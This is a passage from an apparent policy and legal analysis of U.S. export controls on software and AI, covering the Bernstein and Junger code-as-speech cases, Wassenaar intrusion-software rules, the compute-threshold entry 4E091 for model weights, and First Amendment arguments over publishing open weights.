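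### Two court cases about source code

While officials were revising the rules, two professors challenged them under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. The government controlled the export of encryption but not of one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short, fixed-size output that nobody can work back from. Snuffle showed how to turn such a function into an encryption program. Bernstein left the hash function out, so the code, which took up less than four printed pages, could not encrypt anything by itself.

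Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. The department said he needed one for the source code, for instructions in plain English and for an academic paper about the method. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he had sued. A district court ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling by two votes to one.

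The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. A rule that makes them get permission before publishing is therefore a prior restraint, which American courts almost never allow. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which hardly limited them. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral, and no court could review a refusal. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did, but the majority answered that a text keeps its protection even if a computer can also use it.

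Judge Nelson dissented because most people who receive encryption code want to use it to scramble messages, and very few want to read it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as applied to his own academic work, but not argue that they were invalid for everyone. Judge Bright joined the majority but conceded that Nelson had a point and that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

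The victory lost its legal force on 30 September 1999, when the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). Accounts of what followed differ. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government changed the rules before the rehearing, the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000, and Bernstein filed a new complaint that the rules were still too burdensome. In the Clearinghouse's account, the case was still before the district court in July 2003, which is hard to reconcile with an early settlement.

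Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. He also worried that export rules might stop him from admitting foreign students to his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were controlled. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said he would need a licence for an electronic copy if the text contained controlled software.

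The district court sided with the government. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Courts still consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it directly and materially. Foreign availability could matter a lot under this test. Because the encryption rules had changed three months earlier, the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without applying the test to them.

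The two cases decided less than their common summary, "code is speech," suggests. *Junger* binds only courts in the Sixth Circuit's four states, and it held that source code has some protection without deciding how much. *Bernstein* is a withdrawn opinion, though other judges may find it persuasive. It concerned a licensing scheme with no firm deadlines and no court review, so a better-designed scheme might have survived. The majority said that much software is not expressive and took no position on object code, the version in 0s and 1s that a machine runs. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate and grave damage to national security, so the court did not have to weigh such a claim.

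Counting as speech does not necessarily protect code from restriction. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unscrambling DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. The law professor Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, objected to *Junger* that handing someone a padlock is also the best way to explain how it works, yet nobody thinks padlocks are speech. The later discussion of published models covers whether model weights are more like Snuffle or the padlock.

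### Failure or delay

If the controls were meant to keep strong encryption away from people who wanted it, there is a strong case that they failed. PGP reached other countries soon after its release, and one of the strong methods in the 1999 survey was Swiss. A terrorist group or foreign ministry that cared about secrecy could get a good product, and the government eventually dropped most of the rules.

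Most people don't go looking for encryption, however. They use whatever comes with their browser or email program, and American companies made most of those. The controls clearly had an effect here, and some of the best evidence comes from the survey by Hoffman and colleagues that critics cite for the opposite conclusion. The survey describes Brokat, a German company that entered internet banking because German banks could not get strong enough encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a product that sent web traffic through its own 128-bit software wherever the export version of a browser was limited to 40 bits. Customers needed these products because the controls kept strong encryption out of exported browsers.

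Hoffman and colleagues also summarize a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, the main American eavesdropping agency, which concluded that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) criticized export controls as the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption.

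No one seems to have measured how long the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption. PGP showed in 1991 that it could run on a personal computer, and American companies could sell it to most private customers abroad from 2000, so nine years is a reasonable upper limit. Some of that delay would have happened without the controls, because few people bought things online in 1991. What the intelligence agencies gained in those years is secret.

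The harm is easier to see. Foreign banks and shoppers had weaker protection against criminals as well as against American spies. Foreign competitors advertised that American products came with red tape and poor encryption, and the push for key recovery helped them persuade customers that those products had a back door. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s. An attacker who could tamper with a connection could force it to use these keys, in attacks that became known as FREAK and Logjam.

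The controls did little to stop determined users, though they slowed everyone else considerably. This is nearly the opposite of what a policy aimed at terrorists and foreign governments should do, although a spy agency also benefits when careless targets use weak software.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison with AI algorithms is close. A valuable training method may be as short as Snuffle, and anyone who can write it down can print it, post it or explain it in English. A government that tried to license such methods would face Bernstein's arguments again, and people would probably publish the methods in print, as Zimmermann did with PGP's source code.

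Unlike PGP, the weights of a large model are impractical to print. At about 3 kilobytes of text to a page, a terabyte of weights would fill more than 300 million pages. A model of that size also does not run on an ordinary personal computer, as PGP did. A company can sell access to a hosted model instead, which gives it less reason to send the weights abroad.

Cost is the biggest difference between encryption software and AI models. One programmer wrote the first version of PGP, and by 1999 companies in Estonia and on the Isle of Man were making encryption products. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips, so far fewer suppliers can offer a substitute, though some can. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and that, by independent measures, the model was within one generation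 of the American frontier.

Whether a model one generation behind counts as "comparable" depends on what the buyer wants it for. This difficulty hardly arose with encryption, because a 128-bit cipher that nobody could break in 1999 was good enough, and its owner gained little from a better one. An AI developer or an army may gain a lot from a model slightly better than its rival's, so a few years' delay could matter more for AI than it did for encryption. Officials in the 1990s could also roughly define what they were controlling by key length, but there is no equally simple number for what a model can do.

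## Describing what is controlled: from hacking tools to a computing threshold

A control list works only if it covers dangerous items without also covering ordinary ones. Most software has no equivalent of encryption's key length, and since 2013 officials have tried several other ways of describing it.

### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree by consensus on common lists of arms and dual-use items. Each member writes the lists into its own law. In December 2013 the members added tools for breaking into computers to the lists. They wanted to curb exports of commercial spyware such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police agencies, according to Just Security.

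The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) gives the agreed definition of "intrusion software." The term covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract or change data, or divert a program from its standard path so that the program runs instructions from outside. Debuggers and a few other common tools are exempt.

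The members controlled the systems and programs that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* defended this choice because it applied the control to the software on the spyware operator's servers and not to the malware on a victim's device. If the malware had been controlled, anyone who carried an infected laptop abroad would have been exporting a controlled item.

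In May 2015, BIS proposed American rules that would have required a licence to export controlled items to any destination except Canada. BIS would normally have refused a licence for anything with rootkit capabilities (hiding an intruder's presence on a machine) or zero-day exploit capabilities (using a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about). BIS acknowledged that the entry covered penetration testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weak points. It also treated unpublished research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology.

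Security researchers objected that this covered much of their defensive work. Bratus (2015), a public comment by a researcher at Dartmouth College, gives several examples:

- Antivirus companies run captured malware in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, to learn how it behaves. A sandbox is therefore software specially designed to communicate with intrusion software.
- Teachers write deliberately weak programs for students to break into, and the students' solutions meet the definition of intrusion software.
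- Cisco had released a tool that rescued files from the ransomware TeslaCrypt by exploiting a flaw in the ransomware. The rescue tool met the definition too.

BIS tried to answer such worries in a list of questions and answers. It said people could freely share malware samples and explain what caused a vulnerability, and that only the know-how for turning a vulnerability into a reliable attack would need a licence. Bratus replied that researchers cannot separate the two, because a good explanation of an unknown flaw also allows the reader to exploit it. Software makers also care most about flaws that attackers can exploit reliably. Even the usual harmless demonstration, in which a researcher makes Windows open its calculator, diverts a program from its standard path.

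Bratus had an obvious interest in keeping security research unrestricted, but the examples fit the wording. The definition describes a technique, and attackers and defenders use the same techniques. Microsoft also called the definition the main problem and wanted the member states to replace the control or significantly change the definition.

BIS received almost 300 comments on the proposal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the United States then returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members agreed on three changes. They narrowed the wording for hardware and software to "command and control", which describes how an operator directs spyware on other people's machines. They exempted technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also exempted products that only deliver basic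 software updates.

The members had mostly added exemptions for good purposes and left the definition of intrusion software unchanged. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) concluded that many difficult problems remained in describing offensive security tools for multilateral controls.

BIS finally issued a rule in October 2021. It created a licence exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that allows exports of these tools to most countries without a licence. The exception generally excludes government customers in countries of concern and private customers in a smaller group of countries that includes China and Russia. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies in that smaller group can still receive most of the tools. Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the customer will use the tool on a computer system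 without its owner's permission.

The owner's permission distinguishes a penetration test from an illegal intrusion, and examining the software cannot show whether the owner gave it. The drawback of this solution is that the seller has to know its customers. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warned that the exception was so complex that the rule might still discourage legitimate work. However, the number of licences was probably small. BIS counted 980 shipments in 2020 under the existing entries that the rule changed, and only 120 of them, worth about $1.9 million, went to countries where the exception was mostly unavailable.

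BIS postponed the rule from January to 7 March 2022, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022). KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022) reports that BIS published a final version that May. This was more than eight years after the Wassenaar members agreed on the entry.

### A list of whole fields

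While that dispute went on, Congress told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging" technologies essential to national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public how to do this in its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). BIS expected to use the answers to create new entries on the control list, according to the Benton Institute's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018).

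The notice listed fourteen fields as candidates. Clifford Chance's *Commerce Department Request for Comments Forecasts Increased National Security Controls* (2018) reproduces the AI heading, which included "neural networks and deep learning" (for example, brain modelling, time series prediction and classification). The heading also listed genetic algorithms, which improve a solution by repeatedly varying it and keeping the best versions. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* noted that neither the notice nor the statute defined "emerging".

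These headings would have been unworkable as control language, because a field's name is a poor guide to danger. A spam filter uses classification, and a supermarket that forecasts its milk sales uses time-series prediction. Many of the basic methods were also already in textbooks. BIS had only asked a question, however, and had not proposed the headings as control entries.

None of the broad AI headings became an entry, and BIS moved on to much narrower subjects. In October 2021, for example, it asked for comments on a possible control on brain-computer interfaces, a notice that Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security October 2021* (2021) lists. Brain-computer interfaces had been another of the fourteen fields, and three years later BIS was still working out whether and how to control them.

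### Software for reading satellite images

In January 2020 BIS took the opposite approach and wrote an entry so specific that few products could fit it. The entry controlled software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds. Geospatial images are mostly pictures from satellites and aircraft, and a point cloud is a set of measured positions that traces the shape of a scene.

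The software also had to meet four conditions, all of them at once:

1. It has a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. It makes the positive examples more alike by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network on the examples to detect the object.
4. It then finds the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern with that of the examples.

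Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. Such a program raises a military concern because an analyst could use it to find missile launchers in thousands of satellite pictures.

This entry excluded almost everything, not only ordinary photo apps. Software that used typed commands instead of a graphical interface would fall outside it, as would software whose network learned to recognize objects at any angle without the adjustment step. The entry covered the program that trains the network but did not mention the trained network, which is what an army would want to use. Each extra condition excluded more harmless products but also gave a determined exporter another way to avoid the control.

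BIS had put the software in its temporary series, where items stay for one year unless BIS extends the period. BIS extended it twice for this software, to January 2023. The software would then return to EAR99, the category for items with no specific controls, unless BIS gave it a permanent entry or a senior official decided that the national interest required more time. The control has therefore probably lapsed.

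### A targeting program and the model inside it

The munitions rules avoid much of this difficulty because they can describe software by the weapon it belongs to. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in its 2021 rule that software directly related to a defence article stays under the State Department's rules, whatever the Commerce list contains.

Suppose a company trains a general vision model to recognize vehicles and sells it to car parks and traffic authorities. A missile maker buys a copy and builds a targeting program around it. The program uses the model to find a tank in images from the missile's camera, then steers the missile toward it. The targeting program is a munitions item, and contracts, design documents and test records will show that the missile maker built it for a missile. If the missile maker fine-tunes its copy of the model on images from that camera, the new weights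 probably become a munitions item too.

The original vision model remains an ordinary commercial product, even though it does the recognition in both the car park and the missile. The car park's copy would need the same further work before it could guide a missile, but a foreign missile maker could also do that work. A rule based on purpose cannot cover the general model without also covering its use in the car park.

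The most capable AI models are an extreme case of this problem. A single model can write a wedding speech, fix a program, explain chemistry or help plan a cyberattack, and its developer did not design it for any one of these. In January 2025, BIS based its controls on such models on the amount of computing used to train them instead of on what they do.

### ECCN 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added an entry to the control list with the number 4E091. It covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as one addition or multiplication. (The same rule also set national quotas for chips, a matter for the later discussion of chips.)

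The entry had two large exclusions. The first was for models with published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and judged that for the time being the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. The second was for closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free. In practice, an exporter had to work out how many operations it would take to train a model as good as the best open one, using the most efficient published methods. If its own model had used fewer, the entry did not cover it.

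This second exclusion built foreign availability into the definition, which the government had refused to do in its encryption rules of the 1990s. It also let foreign companies affect how far the American control reached. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3, for example, would probably have raised the cutoff to about one generation behind the American frontier.

For models that remained covered, exporters needed a licence for every country. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refuse them for everywhere else. An exception allowed exports without a licence to companies with both their offices and headquarters in those 18 places or the United States. If the building met certain security conditions, such a company could also store the weights in most other countries, but not in China or the other states under arms embargoes.

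Those conditions went into great detail. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, includes the following:

- An outside assessor had to certify every year that the data centre met the government's requirements for highly sensitive systems.
- The server rooms could have no windows. The site needed either a guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
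- The company had to vet anyone with unescorted access, and exclude people who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country.
- The weights had to sit on devices that no other organization used, and the company had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them.

If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. Extracting a terabyte of weights in six months requires a rate of about half a megabit a second, or roughly 21 pages of plain text every second. A busy chat service sends out more than that, so most commercial services would have needed the restricted interface.

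BIS gave the ease of copying weights as a reason both for this strictness and for normally refusing a licence.

### Models trained abroad

Developers could have avoided the entry by training in another country, so BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule for weights. The rule treated the data centre as a factory, the chips as its essential equipment and the weights as its product. If the chips were advanced ones already subject to the EAR, the weights were too.

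A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a model above the computing threshold on Nvidia chips in its own data centre would have needed an American licence to send the weights to its office in Kenya, even if no American had worked on the model. Further training on other chips would not have removed the weights from American control.

This claim of authority reached nearly everyone who could train such a model in 2025, because nearly everyone used chips that the EAR covered. But it did not reach a developer that used only Chinese chips and equipment, or one that published its weights. American officials also cannot inspect a file sent from Abu Dhabi to Nairobi the way they can inspect a shipment of chips. BIS could more easily put pressure on cloud companies, and it told them to treat a foreign customer's request to train such a model as a red flag.

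### Counting operations

An exporter can estimate the number of operations before training begins. The entry includes the derivation. Take a simple model with N parameters. To process one piece of training data, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per parameter, or 2N. It then works backwards to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much, or 4N. The total is 6N for each piece of data, and for D pieces:

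operations ≈ 6 × N × D

For a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Model A has 400 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the largest model Meta published in 2024. Its training takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a third of the limit. Model B has a trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds the limit.

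The count depends on how many parameters a model uses for each token, and many recent models use only a small part of their total. If Model B used 50 billion of its trillion parameters, the count would fall to 6 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold, although the file would be just as large.

A count like this is useful only if it still works when people change, copy or improve a model. BIS had considered at least two of these cases.

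Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to some task through a short period of further training. The entry counts all the training a model has ever had, so a fine-tuned copy of Model B remains controlled, even though fine-tuning on another billion tokens adds only 6 × 10²¹ operations. This seems right, since the copy can do nearly everything the original could.

The rule treated open models more generously. A company could train a published model further and keep the result secret without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the amount needed to match the best open model if that was higher. (The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.) If Model A were open, a company could train it on about 10 trillion more tokens within this allowance. The entry counted only the amount of training, even though a few million tokens of virology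 might make the model more dangerous than all the other added tokens would.

**A distilled model.** Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 50 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens written by Model B. Its own training takes only 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. But under the entry, if more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer also had to count the operations that produced the data. If that model's weights were unpublished, its original training counted too. Model B uses about 10²⁵ operations to write the tokens, and adding its original training brings the total to 1.3 × 10²⁶, so the small model is controlled.

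The rule depended on the honesty of the person doing the distilling. A rival who collected Model B's answers through an ordinary account would be unlikely to apply for a licence, and even an honest developer might not know how many operations had gone into someone else's closed model. The rule also did not count published data, so the same small model would not have been controlled if Model B's answers were on a public website.

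The entry made no allowance for more efficient training methods. If researchers matched Model B's capabilities with half as many training tokens, their model would use 6 × 10²⁵ operations and need no licence.

| Model | Operations counted | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Model B | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Model B, fine-tuned on a billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Small model distilled from B's unpublished outputs | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
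| The same small model, if B's outputs are published | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| A model as good as B, trained on half the tokens | 6 × 10²⁵ | No |

Better methods would also have let stronger models qualify for the exclusion meant for closed models weaker than the best open one. To give exporters certainty, BIS decided not to lower the number of operations it treated as necessary to match an open model as methods improved. Suppose that number was 2 × 10²⁶ when the open model came out. A year later, a company with better methods could train a much stronger closed model with 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations and still be exempt.

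### Is computing a good measure of danger?

The main argument for a computing threshold is practical. BIS pointed out that developers set a computing budget at the outset, so a company knows in advance whether its model will need a licence. Two engineers with the same training records should arrive at about the same number, as they would if they measured a milling machine's precision. A test of what the model can do isn't possible until the model is at least partly trained, and the result depends on the questions and on how hard the testers try.

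Training on this scale is also hard to do by accident or in secret. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that rate, 20,000 of them would take nearly five months to reach 10²⁶. Very few organizations can afford this, so the threshold did not affect universities and small companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security cited research showing that, for a fixed model design, more training computation generally gives better performance. It called training computation a "reasonable proxy" for ability and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

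But designs and methods change. BIS attributed closed models' lead over open ones partly to secret improvements in algorithms, which let their developers get more ability from the same amount of computing. So the companies the entry was meant to cover were also best able to make it out of date. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, and the entry did not count computing done after training.

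Training compute is a worse proxy for particular dangers than for general ability. One of BIS's examples of a dangerous system was a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help people without expertise design weapons. A specialized model like that can be useful with far less training than a general one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold, but the export entry used a single threshold for all models.

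BIS chose the 10²⁶ threshold partly because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. It also cited a forecast by government experts that the next generation of models would make dangerous activities significantly easier, but the rule gave no test results distinguishing models just above the threshold from those just below it.

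A computing threshold is therefore more convincing as a way to choose which models to examine than as a way to decide which may be exported. If a harmless model exceeds a threshold that only triggers an examination, its developer loses some time. Under 4E091, the same model would normally have been refused a licence for most of the world. Both uses miss dangerous models below the threshold. An export entry would also need regular revision to keep up with better training methods.

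### Withdrawal

BIS never had to revise the threshold, because it never enforced the rule. The entry took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. In May, after protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations, however, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), nobody was sure which parts of it still mattered.

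The entry remained there for another eighteen months. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, in the same document that introduced the new controls on remote access to chips. No company had needed a licence under the entry in practice, so there is no record of how well exporters could count their operations or how often BIS would have refused a licence.

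When the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, 4E091 was still formally on the list. It would have been of little use for that purpose, because it was written to restrict where the weights could go while leaving people abroad free to use the models over a network.

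## Published models and the freedom to publish

American export rules mostly stop applying to software and technology once somebody publishes them. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, an unclassified item is published when it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further ..." Examples include a magazine that anyone can buy, a book in a public library, a handout at an open conference and a page on a public website. A manuscript submitted to a journal's editors also qualifies if its author wants it published.

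Publishing a model takes it outside the EAR, apart from a few special cases such as encryption. A Chinese weapons institute may then download the same file as a student in Ohio, and nobody has to check the Country Chart or the Entity List. The developer does not need permission to post the file either, because posting it removes it from the rules. The rules exclude published material partly because officials cannot keep from foreigners what anyone can read in a library, and partly because the Constitution protects speech.

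BIS used this definition when it exempted open-weight models from the 2025 entry on model weights, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says BIS exempted them because a file cannot be contained after its release, but BIS had also argued that open models did more good than harm.

### Four ways to release a model

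Suppose an American company has trained a model whose weights would need a licence if they were unpublished.

Model weights posted on a public website for anyone to download are published. Charging a fee would probably make no difference, as long as anyone could pay it.

Whether model weights released under a restrictive licence count as published depends on what the licence restricts. Meta's licence for Llama 2 listed forbidden uses and excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, but it let people pass the weights on. Those weights were probably published, because the definition concerns dissemination, not use. A licence that let everyone download the weights but forbade sharing them would be a harder case. On a plain reading, that is a restriction on further dissemination, but copyright also stops people who buy a book from copying it, and the book still counts as published.

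Giving a model's weights to a thousand approved users is not publication, because the company chooses who gets them. Meta shared its first LLaMA model this way before it leaked. The EAR's definition of publication does not specify who must make the item available, so one could argue that the anonymous poster on 4chan published the model. BIS would presumably reject this argument, since it would let a thief remove the controls on any file by putting it online.

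A hosted model stays unpublished even if it is free and a billion people use it, because none of them receives the weights.

So the company might need a licence to send its weights to one trusted laboratory in Kenya, but not to publish them for anyone to use. This result follows from the definition, without anyone having assessed which release is more dangerous.

### The gun files

The closest precedent for controlling files that are already online is a dispute over guns. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that people could make almost entirely on a 3-D printer. Users downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down while it decided whether the munitions rules covered them. The group complied, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

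The munitions rules also exempt public information. But the department held that people needed its approval before making technical data public, which is the reverse of how the EAR work.

The department took about two years to classify the files. Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for permission to post them while the case went on. The trial judge refused, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the refusal two to one. The majority compared the harm from each possible mistake, without deciding whether the files were speech. Wrongly keeping the files offline would cause the group some delay, while wrongly allowing them online would make them available permanently. This reasoning would help the government in a case about unreleased model weights, but it is much weaker for files already on other websites.

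The government agreed in a 2018 settlement to let the files be posted, but several states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change. In 2020 the government moved many firearms from the State Department's list to Commerce's, and BIS added an exception to its definition of "published." Under the exception, internet files that a printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stay under the EAR even if anyone can download them.

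This exception probably matters more for AI than the lawsuits, none of which settled whether gun files are speech. BIS brought published files back under control by amending one section to describe them by what a machine could do with them. It could write a similar paragraph about weights that are ready to load onto a server. That would bind American companies that had not yet released a model, but it would do very little about copies already abroad, as the Liberator files are still easy to find.

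### Are model weights speech?

The constitutional objection to licensing open weights has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computer code can be speech.
2. Model weights are like computer code.
3. A rule that people must get a licence before they publish is a prior restraint on speech.
4. So a licence requirement for publishing weights is unconstitutional.

The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to the Commerce Department, takes roughly this view and extends it to using open models as well as publishing them.

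After *Bernstein* and *Junger*, few lawyers would deny that code can be speech, but the government often wins anyway. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025) gives several examples, including an export case in which an engineer was charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. The engineer argued that code is speech, but a federal court in Arizona let the charge stand in 2008. Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that judges disagree about whether software is speech but tend to accept the government's interest in regulating what the software does.

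The most disputed premise is that weights are comparable to code. Rozenshtein argues that people write source code partly to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly control what a machine does. A programmer can read the code for a small model in a minute, but even an expert learns nothing from reading its weights. Weights are more like object code, on which the *Bernstein* majority took no position.

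Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game on the ground that nobody can read its object code. He thinks this rarely matters, because most people use hosted models and do not need the weights. Second, someone might post weights as a protest against AI regulation, which would itself express a message. The government could still win that case if the restriction served an important interest unrelated to suppressing the message and went no further than that interest required.

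*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the best case on the other side. Under strict scrutiny, a law survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Paradis argues that weights are data, not instructions, because the instructions are in the separate program that runs the model. In a language model, those data represent a large collection of human speech, which people selected and arranged so that the model would describe the world in a certain way. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects curated collections of other people's speech, even when companies use algorithms to curate them.

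Paradis also answers the objection that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in an optical fibre either, yet the law protects the music and words they carry. The government also cannot censor instrumental music, even though it has no literal meaning.

This answer is only partly convincing. A CD player turns the pits into the recording that the musicians made, whereas a language model produces whatever its users ask for, including contradictory statements that its developer never saw. Paradis concedes this difference but argues that it doesn't matter under existing law. That may be right, but no court has had to decide it. The argument is also limited to language models, which leaves out some of the models that worry officials most. Paradis assumes, for example, that a model of protein folding has only the protection given to scientific data.

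Mark and Scher conclude nearly the opposite. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably does not protect weights. Paradis would protect algorithms less than weights, because he regards algorithms as instructions. Algorithms are already the hardest part of an AI system to keep from spreading. If Mark and Scher are right, export controls on them would also be the hardest to defend in court.

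### Licences before publication

If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint. The requirement could still be constitutional, because American law distinguishes an outright ban from a licensing scheme.

To ban a particular publication in advance, the government has to show that the harm would be direct, immediate and irreparable. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a district court stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher doubt that a court would accept predictions about AI as readily as evidence about hydrogen bombs.

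A licensing scheme has an easier test. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that it needs if it covers speech:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The ordinary export licence falls short of this. An applicant has to persuade BIS, and ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the statute under which people normally challenge federal agencies in court. BIS has even fewer standards to follow when it issues an is-informed letter. So if weights are speech, BIS could not safely extend its usual procedure to published models, though a scheme Congress designed for the purpose might survive a constitutional challenge.

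The government would also have to justify the restriction itself. Mark and Scher think it could, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations. The government did not have to show that an attack was imminent. But the law in that case covered only help given to particular organizations or in coordination with them, and people remained free to speak independently. The case therefore supports a ban on sending weights to a listed customer better than it supports a ban on posting them publicly.

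Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the government another argument. It contends that if the government restricts the transmission of weights because they enable dangerous abilities, it is regulating what the weights do rather than what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions, even on source code. A court that agreed would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the rule be substantially related to an important government interest.

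Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme either way. This seems sensible, because the safeguards would burden the government fairly little. A scheme with published criteria, a deadline for decisions and judicial review would survive a First Amendment challenge if courts held that weights are speech, and it would give developers quicker and more predictable decisions even if they did not. The deadline would be the hardest requirement to meet, since testing a new model thoroughly takes time.

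No court has ruled on whether model weights are protected speech, and the argument that code is speech is weaker than its supporters suggest. It gives the government good reason to avoid a vague licensing rule, but it probably would not block a carefully drafted one.

### What controls can reach after publication

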